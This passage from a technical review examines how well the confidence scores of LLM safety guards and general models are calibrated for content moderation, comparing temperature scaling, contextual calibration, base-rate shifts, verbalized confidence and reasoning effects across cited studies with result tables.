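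Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards are poorly calibrated because their developers trained them on replies from a single model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ECE of HarmBench-Mistral and WildGuard also varies widely, even though their developers used replies from a wider range of models. Calibration also depends on how clearly a chatbot refuses. Most guards had an ECE of zero on replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because the attacks failed and produced plain refusals that were easy to judge.

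Another cause is that guards can score a reply partly on the harmfulness of the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and replaced every reply with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts, but 16.4% after harmful ones. The score for a chatbot's polite refusal of a dangerous request could therefore partly reflect the request.

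### Guards released in 2025 and 2026

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with older ones on seven datasets and introduces a new guard, LLaDA-Guard. One of the datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

| Guard | Year | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | Average log loss |
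|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 10.9% | 23.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12.7% | 7.0% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 2026 | 8.8% | 15.1% | 0.33 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A wrong verdict at 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 6.9, while answering 50% every time gives 0.69. Llama Guard 4's log loss was worse than if it had answered 50% every time, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was unremarkable.

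Unlike the other guard models, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can restore them when given the label "safe" and again when given the label "unsafe". It then chooses the label that makes the words easier to restore. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but its developers ran the comparison, and on the OpenAI dataset its ECE of 16.0% was more than twice that of Llama Guard 3.

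Lek and colleagues also found that newer guards still confuse prompts with replies. They attached the same 250 safe replies first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. Qwen3Guard classified the replies as unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompts were unsafe, and Llama Guard 4 did so 13 points more often. The difference was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and replies.

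The two audits found different calibration errors for guards they both tested. On the OpenAI dataset, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard and 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 20.6% and about 7%. Both teams used the public versions of the guards, so differences in the test procedure probably explain the gap. An ECE from one paper is therefore a poor basis for judging a guard tested in another.

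### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two allowed answers, if $d$ is the gap between the logit of the chosen answer and that of the other, the confidence becomes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, a gap of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99. The same gap gives 0.91 at $T = 2$ and 0.76 at $T = 4$. Temperatures below 1 make the model more confident.

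To choose $T$, a developer runs the guard on labelled items, records the logits, tries different temperatures, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. The guard doesn't need retraining. Its verdicts stay the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. If the guard chooses between only two answers, the order of the scores, and therefore of the review queue, also stays the same.

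A temperature can also overfit the sample used to set it. *ConformalGuard* (2026) adds that temperature scaling does not guarantee a limit on the rate of wrong flags at a given threshold, even when it lowers ECE on average.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a different fault, which is a guard's bias towards one answer even without any content to judge. The developer sends the guard its usual instructions with an empty item, such as a single space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) notes that this shows whether the guard leans towards one label when there is nothing to judge. For each real item, the software divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability for the empty item, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

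The first Llama Guard gives a single space a 75.5% probability of being safe. The correction divides the model's probabilities for a real prompt by its probabilities for the space. If the prompt has a 60% probability of being safe, this gives $0.60/0.755 = 0.79$ for safe and $0.40/0.245 = 1.63$ for unsafe, which rescale to 33% and 67%. The correction changes the verdict from safe to unsafe, which temperature scaling cannot do.

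This method needs no labels, so a developer can use it on a new kind of content from the first day. It needs the guard's probabilities and control over its instructions. It also assumes that the guard's output for a blank message reveals a bias, but a blank message may in fact be safe. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt that WildGuard rated 99% safe is then rated 67% unsafe.

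### Where the two repairs worked

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and then applied that temperature to all the other datasets. For contextual calibration, they used a space as the content-free input. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE).

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Replies: original | Temperature | Contextual |
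|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
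| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, usually by a few points. It made MD-Judge's calibration worse, which is unsurprising because that guard wasn't overconfident. Scaling did little on prompts, and the averages overstate even those small gains because they include XSTest, the dataset used to set the temperatures. Without XSTest, Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts falls by 0.7 points instead of 2.2.

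Temperature scaling reduces calibration error much more when the temperature is fitted on labeled examples similar to the content being moderated. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on just 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data, which lowered Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3 on replies, the WildGuardMix temperature lowered ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0%.

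Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective there. But these averages overstate the benefit, because two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful items. Most of these guards lean towards "safe", so any correction that pushes them towards "unsafe" improves their results on those two datasets. On the five datasets that contain both safe and harmful prompts, the average ECE fell only for Llama Guard (from 19.7% to 17.8%) and Aegis-Defensive (from 19.7% to 15.2%), and it rose for the other four. The effect is clearest for WildGuard, whose ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI dataset.

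Liu and colleagues tried a third repair, batch calibration, which estimates the guard's bias from its average output over a batch of unlabelled items. The method does not reliably distinguish a biased guard from an unusual batch. WildGuard correctly classified nearly all the HarmBench prompts as unsafe, but batch calibration treated this as bias and raised ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%.

### Training for calibration

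A developer can also work on calibration while training the model. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be robust to changes in wording improved their calibration about as much as temperature scaling did, although calibration was not the goal.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, made calibration an explicit goal. They trained general Qwen3 models, not guard models, on 500 items from the OpenAI dataset. They first compared two common training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to the correct label. Reinforcement learning has the model write out its reasoning before the verdict and rewards it if the verdict is right. Reinforcement learning usually gave better accuracy but left the models very overconfident.

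Two experiments help explain why. The researchers first sampled 64 answers per item from the untrained models. On the moderation data, 94.6% to 99.8% of the answers gave the verdict a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no cautious answers to reward. They next replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the verdict therefore measures how clearly the written reasoning points to an answer, even if that reasoning is wrong.

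Their remedy treats the verdict separately from the reasoning, which is still trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the verdict is right, training pushes its probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, training pushes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" towards 50% each. The researchers avoid pushing a wrong verdict's probability below 50%, because the model would then output a verdict that contradicts its reasoning.

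| Training | 1.7B model: accuracy | ECE | 8B model: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 16.2% | 81.8% | 17.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.7% | 3.5% | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 12.2% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| Calibration-aware version | 88.6% | 8.7% | 88.5% | 7.1% |

On the rest of the OpenAI dataset, the new method makes the smaller model clearly more accurate than supervised fine-tuning does, by nearly five points, but with a higher ECE. In the larger model, supervised fine-tuning is almost as accurate and better calibrated, and it doesn't require the model to generate any reasoning. On XSTest, which the models had not trained on, the larger model did slightly better with the new method, at 88.7% accuracy and 6.4% ECE, compared with 86.8% and 6.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

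Adjusting the scores after training can also provide much of the benefit. Isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with a rising step function fitted to labelled items, cut the larger model's ECE on the OpenAI dataset to 4.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and to 3.8% after the new method. On XSTest, the ordinary version had the lower ECE, at 1.6% against 3.5%. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They did not report how well confidence separated errors from correct classifications.

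Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, ProbGuard, to estimate the probability that an unfinished reply would become harmful. They had a chatbot complete each opening 16 times and used the fraction of completions that a judge model labelled unsafe as the training target. For Qwen3-8B's replies on one dataset, ECE after ten tokens was 2.5% for ProbGuard, 26.6% for Qwen3Guard and 35.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard from OpenAI. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they measure forecasts rather than verdicts on finished text. The comparison between guards favours ProbGuard because the same judge model produced both its training targets and the test targets.

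### How common harm is

Even a guard with an ECE of zero on a benchmark can be badly calibrated in use, because the share of items with a given score that are harmful depends on how common harm is. In a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless items, a guard gives a 0.90 probability of harm to 900 of the harmful items and 100 of the harmless ones. That score is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, because 90% of the items that get it are harmful.

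Now suppose the same guard screens a million items, of which 2% are harmful, and the content within each class is unchanged. The guard still gives 0.90 to 9% of the harmful items, which is 1,800, and to 1% of the harmless ones, which is 9,800. Only 1,800 of these 11,600 items are harmful, so a score of 0.90 now means a probability of about 0.16. In general, if $p$ is the calibrated probability on the benchmark, $\pi$ the share of harmful items there and $\pi'$ the share in use, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

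$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

| Probability of harm when 50% of items are harmful | When 10% are | When 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When harmful posts become rarer, a guard model's flags become less reliable and its passes more reliable. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, human review is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 0.05 and 0.80. If a post scores 0.90 but its actual probability of harm is within that range, software that trusts the score would remove a post that should go to a reviewer.

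The benchmarks in these audits contain many harmful prompts. In the data used by Liu and colleagues, harmful prompts make up 13% of ToxicChat (which comes from real users of a chatbot demo), 31% of the OpenAI dataset, 44% of WildGuardMix and all of two other sets. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability assumes that harmful and harmless items are equally common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the true proportion is often unknown in practice.

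Temperature scaling cannot correct for a difference in how common harm is, because it leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50 whatever the temperature. Adjusting scores calibrated on 50% harmful items to traffic with 2% requires subtracting about 3.9 from the logit of "unsafe". Platt scaling can make this correction because it learns a shift as well as a scale, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. A platform could fit it on labelled items from its own traffic, or estimate how common harm is there and calculate the shift from that. Either method needs a fairly large random sample. If 2% of items are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 harmful ones, but could easily contain 12 or 28. Depending on which count the platform used, a score of 0.90 would be corrected to anywhere from 0.10 to 0.21.

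The formula also requires both harmful and harmless items in deployment to resemble their counterparts in the benchmark. Jailbreaks and new slang break that condition because they change the scores that harmful content gets. Knowing how common harmful content is isn't enough to calculate the size of that change.

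## Token probability, self-reported confidence and repeated sampling compared

The audits of guard models measured the token probability of each verdict. With general-purpose models, confidence can also be measured by asking the model to state it in words or by having it judge the same item several times. In most tests on moderation data, token probability works best for choosing what people should review, even though its raw values are often worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

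### An early comparison on implicit hate speech

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the three signals on implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without openly hateful words. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on three datasets, including ToxiGen. To measure sampling agreement, they varied the form of the question or the worked examples between runs, so the score measured agreement across prompts as well as across random draws.

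They measured how well confidence separates wrong verdicts from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Signal | Latent Hatred: AUROC | ECE | SBIC: AUROC | ECE | ToxiGen: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.858 | 0.067 | 0.959 | 0.045 |
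| Verbalized confidence | 0.580 | 0.054 | 0.627 | 0.085 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.575 | 0.170 | 0.671 | 0.070 | 0.704 | 0.035 |

Token probability had the highest AUROC for all three models on all three datasets. Mixtral's self-reported confidence was useless for ranking, with an AUROC between 0.495 and 0.501.

No signal had the lowest ECE on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to clustering, meaning that each signal's scores stayed in much the same narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. GPT-3.5-Turbo's token probabilities and agreement scores were mostly above 0.9, close to its high accuracy on ToxiGen. Its verbalized scores were lower and so closer to its accuracy on Latent Hatred, where it made many more mistakes. Mixtral's token probabilities were low, so unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo's, they had a lower ECE on Latent Hatred (0.048) than on ToxiGen (0.220).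 When a signal's scores vary this little, a low ECE can mean only that they happen to be close to the model's accuracy on that dataset.

The models may have copied the range of their verbalized scores from the prompt, whose six worked examples gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%.

### Six general models on the same items

Hu repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and more varied content. The Safety-Flag benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven datasets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. About half the items in each are harmful. Six open general-purpose models, each with 7 to 32 billion parameters, judged every item.

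All six models were overconfident. Their token probability averaged 94%, but Hu found only 74% of their verdicts right. The next table compares the signals. Its last column gives each model's error rate, which is roughly the AURC of a random ordering.

| Model | ECE: token | ECE: verbalized | AURC: token | AURC: verbalized | AURC: sampling | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
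| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 0.464 |

For every model, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than token probability but was worse at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. The clearest case is OLMo-2-7B. Its verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE in the table, 0.040, but sorting its verdicts by that score was hardly better than putting them in random order.

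Sampling agreement over five answers did only slightly better than a random order. This is to be expected if a model answers directly and the software repeats the same prompt without altering the token probabilities. Each answer is then a random draw from those probabilities, and agreement is a rough estimate of a number that the software could have read exactly. At a token probability of 0.99, all five answers match 95% of the time, and at 0.90 they still match 59% of the time, so many verdicts of quite different confidence tie at an agreement score of 1.0. More samples help, but slowly. When Zhang and colleagues went from 3 runs to 13, AUROC rose and then levelled off below that of token probability, even though their runs also varied the examples.

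### What one temperature changes

The calibration advantage of self-reported confidence mostly disappears after temperature scaling. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | Token ECE before | Token ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
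| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

These are large corrections. A temperature of 9.0 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.62. After scaling, token probability had a lower ECE than raw verbalized confidence for all six models except OLMo. The comparison slightly favours token probability, because verbalized confidence could also be recalibrated on labelled items. It also overstates the benefit of temperature scaling, because Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mix of datasets, whereas the guard audits found much smaller gains when the content changed.

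Llama-3.1-8B kept the highest ECE because its errors were one-sided. It wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Its token ECE was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of flags and passes alike, so it cannot correct miscalibration that occurs almost entirely in the flags.

### Removing the least confident half

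Hu tested how well confidence picks items for review by removing the verdicts with the lowest token probability and measuring the error rate among the rest. Temperature scaling cannot improve this selection. The last column below is derived from Hu's error rates.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% | Share of errors in the removed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
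| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |

A random half of the items would contain 50% of the errors, so confidence helped to find errors in every case. But half of all content is a lot for people to review, and even with that half removed, Gemma-2-9B got about one in twelve of the remaining verdicts wrong. Removing a fifth of the items lowered its error rate only from 17.3% to 12.6%.

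OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on almost a quarter of the verdicts it was most confident about. It missed 54% of the harmful items overall and 94% of those from BeaverTails. Part of the problem is that the same confidence score can imply a different chance of error on different content. When Hu removed the least confident half of each dataset separately, OLMo's average error rate fell to 19.3% instead of 24.7%. A platform using OLMo on several kinds of content would therefore do better with a separate threshold for each.

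Token probability can also reflect the layout of the question. With the options in Hu's prompt in their original order, OLMo wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless items in the Ethics dataset and missed 80% of the harmful ones. After the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" were swapped, it wrongly flagged 73% and missed 2%. Some of the probability it gave to an answer evidently came from a preference for a letter or a position. Across four models and three datasets, the swap changed which type of error was more common in 4 of 12 cases, all of them for OLMo or Gemma-2-9B.

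### Guards on the same items

Hu also ran four guard models on the benchmark, leaving out the Ethics items because everyday immorality falls outside the guards' policies.

| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
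| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guard models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the general-model average and flagged fewer harmless items, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful ones. ShieldGemma's confidence scores were also worse than the average general model's at separating errors from correct decisions. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the harmful items it missed were outside that policy.

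Most of the general models had a lower ECE than their average, which Llama-3.1-8B raises. Without that model, the average would be about 0.17, close to ShieldGemma's. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. On datasets without a documented overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

### Coarse scores and a way to refine them

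Models asked to verbalize their confidence keep writing the same few numbers, a practical drawback that ECE does not measure. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values and stated 95% confidence for more than half of the reviews.

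This leaves few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%. In moderation, a jump of this size could give human moderators more cases than they could handle.

The Amazon researchers' remedy weights the possible digits by their probabilities, as the hybrid method for one-digit scores does, but for the tens and units separately. If $P_1(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ in the tens place and $P_2(d)$ its probability in the units place, the refined score is

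$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d)$$

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the score is 91 instead of 95. The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent, because a model that had begun with 8 might have continued differently. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit determines most of the score.

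On the film reviews, the method produced 630 different confidence values, and rejecting 28.1% of the reviews was enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. The method doesn't make the model less overconfident. Averaged over four classification datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.234 with the refined scores and 0.235 with the plain ones.

These datasets cover sentiment, topics and product searches, and the results suggest that token probability's lead on moderation data is not universal. Qwen3-32B's plain verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.623 for token probability and 0.670 for the refined scores. The refined scores also had the highest average accuracy as the software rejected more and more items, at 0.736, but on this measure token probability was slightly ahead of plain verbalized confidence, at 0.723 against 0.713.

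The second measure depends on how researchers fill the gaps between thresholds. Many draw a straight line across each gap, which credits a coarse signal with intermediate results that no threshold can produce. Agreement over four samples scored 0.808 with straight lines, the best of five methods. With steps, which assume no improvement until the next real threshold, it scored 0.683 and came last. This choice may explain part of the disagreement in the literature about repeated sampling.

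### A separate confidence value

Some newer systems return a confidence value in addition to the probabilities of the answers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. System One models read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a number instead of text. For a question with fixed options, they return the chosen option, a probability for each option and a separate confidence value.

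The researchers examined the effect of automating every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8. In the tests below, Jev also received similar posts that people had already judged. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict for the first three datasets, and for the last two it must also pick the rule that a post breaks.

| Content | Jev's accuracy, all items | Share automated | Accuracy of automated verdicts |
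|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Tweets (OLID) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Social media posts (HateXplain) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Reddit rules, test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |

Jev's confidence was useful everywhere, but the same threshold gave error rates from under 6% to over 32%. Laya's confidence was much less useful. On the Bluesky posts, 19.2% of its verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.8, and 63.4% of those were right, slightly below its overall accuracy. On Reddit rules, its confidence averaged 7 to 21 points too low, depending on what information Laya received.

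The Bluesky results also allow a comparison between the separate confidence and the ordinary option probability. Mazzoni and Failla report Brier scores for both, meaning the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. They compare the probability of "unsafe" with the label, and the confidence with whether the verdict was right. With two options these are equivalent tests: if $p$ is the probability of "unsafe" and $y$ is 1 for unsafe posts, the squared error for a "safe" verdict is

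$$\bigl((1-p)-(1-y)\bigr)^2 = (p-y)^2$$

For Jev, the Brier score was 0.097 for the option probability and 0.111 for the separate confidence. For Laya, the scores were 0.255 and 0.346. Lower is better, so the separate confidence was less accurate than the option probability on this dataset. However, Brier scores combine calibration with ranking, so the separate confidence could still be better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

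### Asking for confidence can change the label

Token probability can be read without changing the prompt, but verbalized confidence requires an extra instruction. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that instruction affects the label a model gives. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The 12 prompt designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state a confidence. Each design was run three times.

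Asking models for their confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by an average of 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. Repeating the same design typically moved these shares by about 0.4 points, so the change in offensive labels is larger than ordinary random variation. The effect varied widely between models. The request lowered the hate speech share by 12.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.5 for GPT-5.4, but raised it by 2.7 for Llama 4. These are net changes, so if the request switched 50 labels from yes to no and another 50 from no to yes, the share would stay the same.

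A developer who adds a confidence question has to measure accuracy again with the new prompt. The confidence also depends on the prompt. Showing the models six tweets at a time lowered their average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. A platform with a fixed confidence threshold could therefore send many more posts to reviewers just because it had started batching posts to save money.

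Reiter and colleagues then compared stated confidence with four kinds of agreement.

| Agreement with | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and design, run again | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The same model, different design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| The majority of human raters | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| One human rater | 0.218 | 0.163 |

The confidence scores predict the model's agreement with itself better than its agreement with people. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence is no substitute for testing several designs. That is right for estimating how common hate speech is, but their results are more encouraging for routing than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5.4's confidence identified the tweets whose labels changed between designs with an AUROC of about 0.93 for both questions. Reviewers could use it to find unstable labels, but they would still miss stable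 labels that people disagree with. Those matter because most labels were stable, with GPT-5.4 changing its label on only about 14% of tweets.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This often makes the verdict more accurate, but the verdict's token probability then depends on that reasoning as well as on the post.

Hu's tests give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a larger model's reasoning, was right on 81.5% of the items, compared with 53.6% for the original, and its ECE was 0.109 instead of 0.368. But the two models differ in training as well as in whether they reason, and the original was an unusually poor moderator. Qwen2.5-7B, which answered directly, is a fairer comparison for error ranking. It was slightly less accurate than R1-Distill, at 79.5%, but had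 a better AURC, at 0.096 against 0.121.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without written reasoning. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe items, a fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of harmful content without reasoning but only 13.8% with it. Yet reasoning generally improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

The cause was a loss of detail at the top of the scale. With reasoning, most scores for "unsafe" were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and wrong flags scored about as high as correct ones. On one set of chatbot replies, the reasoning guard caught 97.4% of the harmful replies at the ordinary threshold but none at the strict one, because some safe replies scored as high as any harmful reply did. Chegini and colleagues also interrupted models during their reasoning to read the probability so far. For one harmless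 prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. They found a similar average rise across wrong flags, although some rise is expected because these cases were selected for ending as flags.

The two studies are compatible, because accuracy and the ranking of the most confident verdicts can move in opposite directions. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same loss outside moderation. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the AUROC of its token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely above chance, while that of its verbalized confidence stayed at about 0.66. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning modestly improved verbalized confidence, but in their tests token probability remained much better when false alarms had to be rare. The better signal after reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

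Two papers on guard models question whether the reasoning affects the verdict much. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that regenerating the reasoning changed the final verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe, which estimates the verdict from the guard's internal state, gave an average confidence of 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found changes in 2.5% of text verdicts and no useful relation between reasoning length and whether the verdict was right.

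These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, in which replacing a model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict nearly always reversed the answer. Both can be true if a guard's first reading of the post largely determines which side it argues for, and the verdict then follows from the argument. A high token probability at the end would be weak evidence that the first reading was right. Repeated sampling would not help much either, since the guard would usually argue for the same side again.

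One response is to take a score before the reasoning begins. *CALIBER* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of how likely the model is to solve a problem of this kind, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether the particular answer is right. Its tests use mathematics and general questions, but the distinction applies to moderation too. Chegini and colleagues combined the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one, which preserved the accuracy of reasoning and recovered much of the performance at strict thresholds. The direct answer adds little computation, because it requires the probabilities of only one token.

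### When token probabilities are hidden

This remedy, like the weighting of digits, is impossible if the provider hides token probabilities. Hu obtained them for GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's interface, but GPT-5.4-mini's interface hides them, so a platform can lose its best signal when it upgrades to a newer model from the same company. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not return token probabilities, which is too broad for OpenAI at least.

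The remaining options are to change the prompt or ask the model more than once. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through Bedrock, to state its confidence, 96% of its scores fell on five values. Averaging its stated confidence over four answers reduced that share to 42% and ranked errors better, but used about four times as many tokens as asking once. Asking for its two best guesses, with a confidence for each, used far fewer tokens than averaging and lowered ECE from 0.184 to 0.131, although the scores were still coarse.

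### How far the results reach frontier models

Most of the direct comparisons use open models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The temperatures and ECE values they report should not be applied to other models. Token probability's advantage is better supported, because it held for every model that Zhang and colleagues or Hu compared on moderation data, but none of those models is at the current frontier.

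A more accurate model doesn't necessarily rank its answers better by confidence. Hu found GPT-4.1-mini more accurate than Gemma-2-9B (84.7% vs. 82.7%), but its AURC was worse (0.093 vs. 0.082). In tests by Reiter and colleagues, GPT-5.4's stated confidence matched individual raters' judgments of hate speech less closely than that of the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini, with an ECE of 0.175 compared with 0.130.

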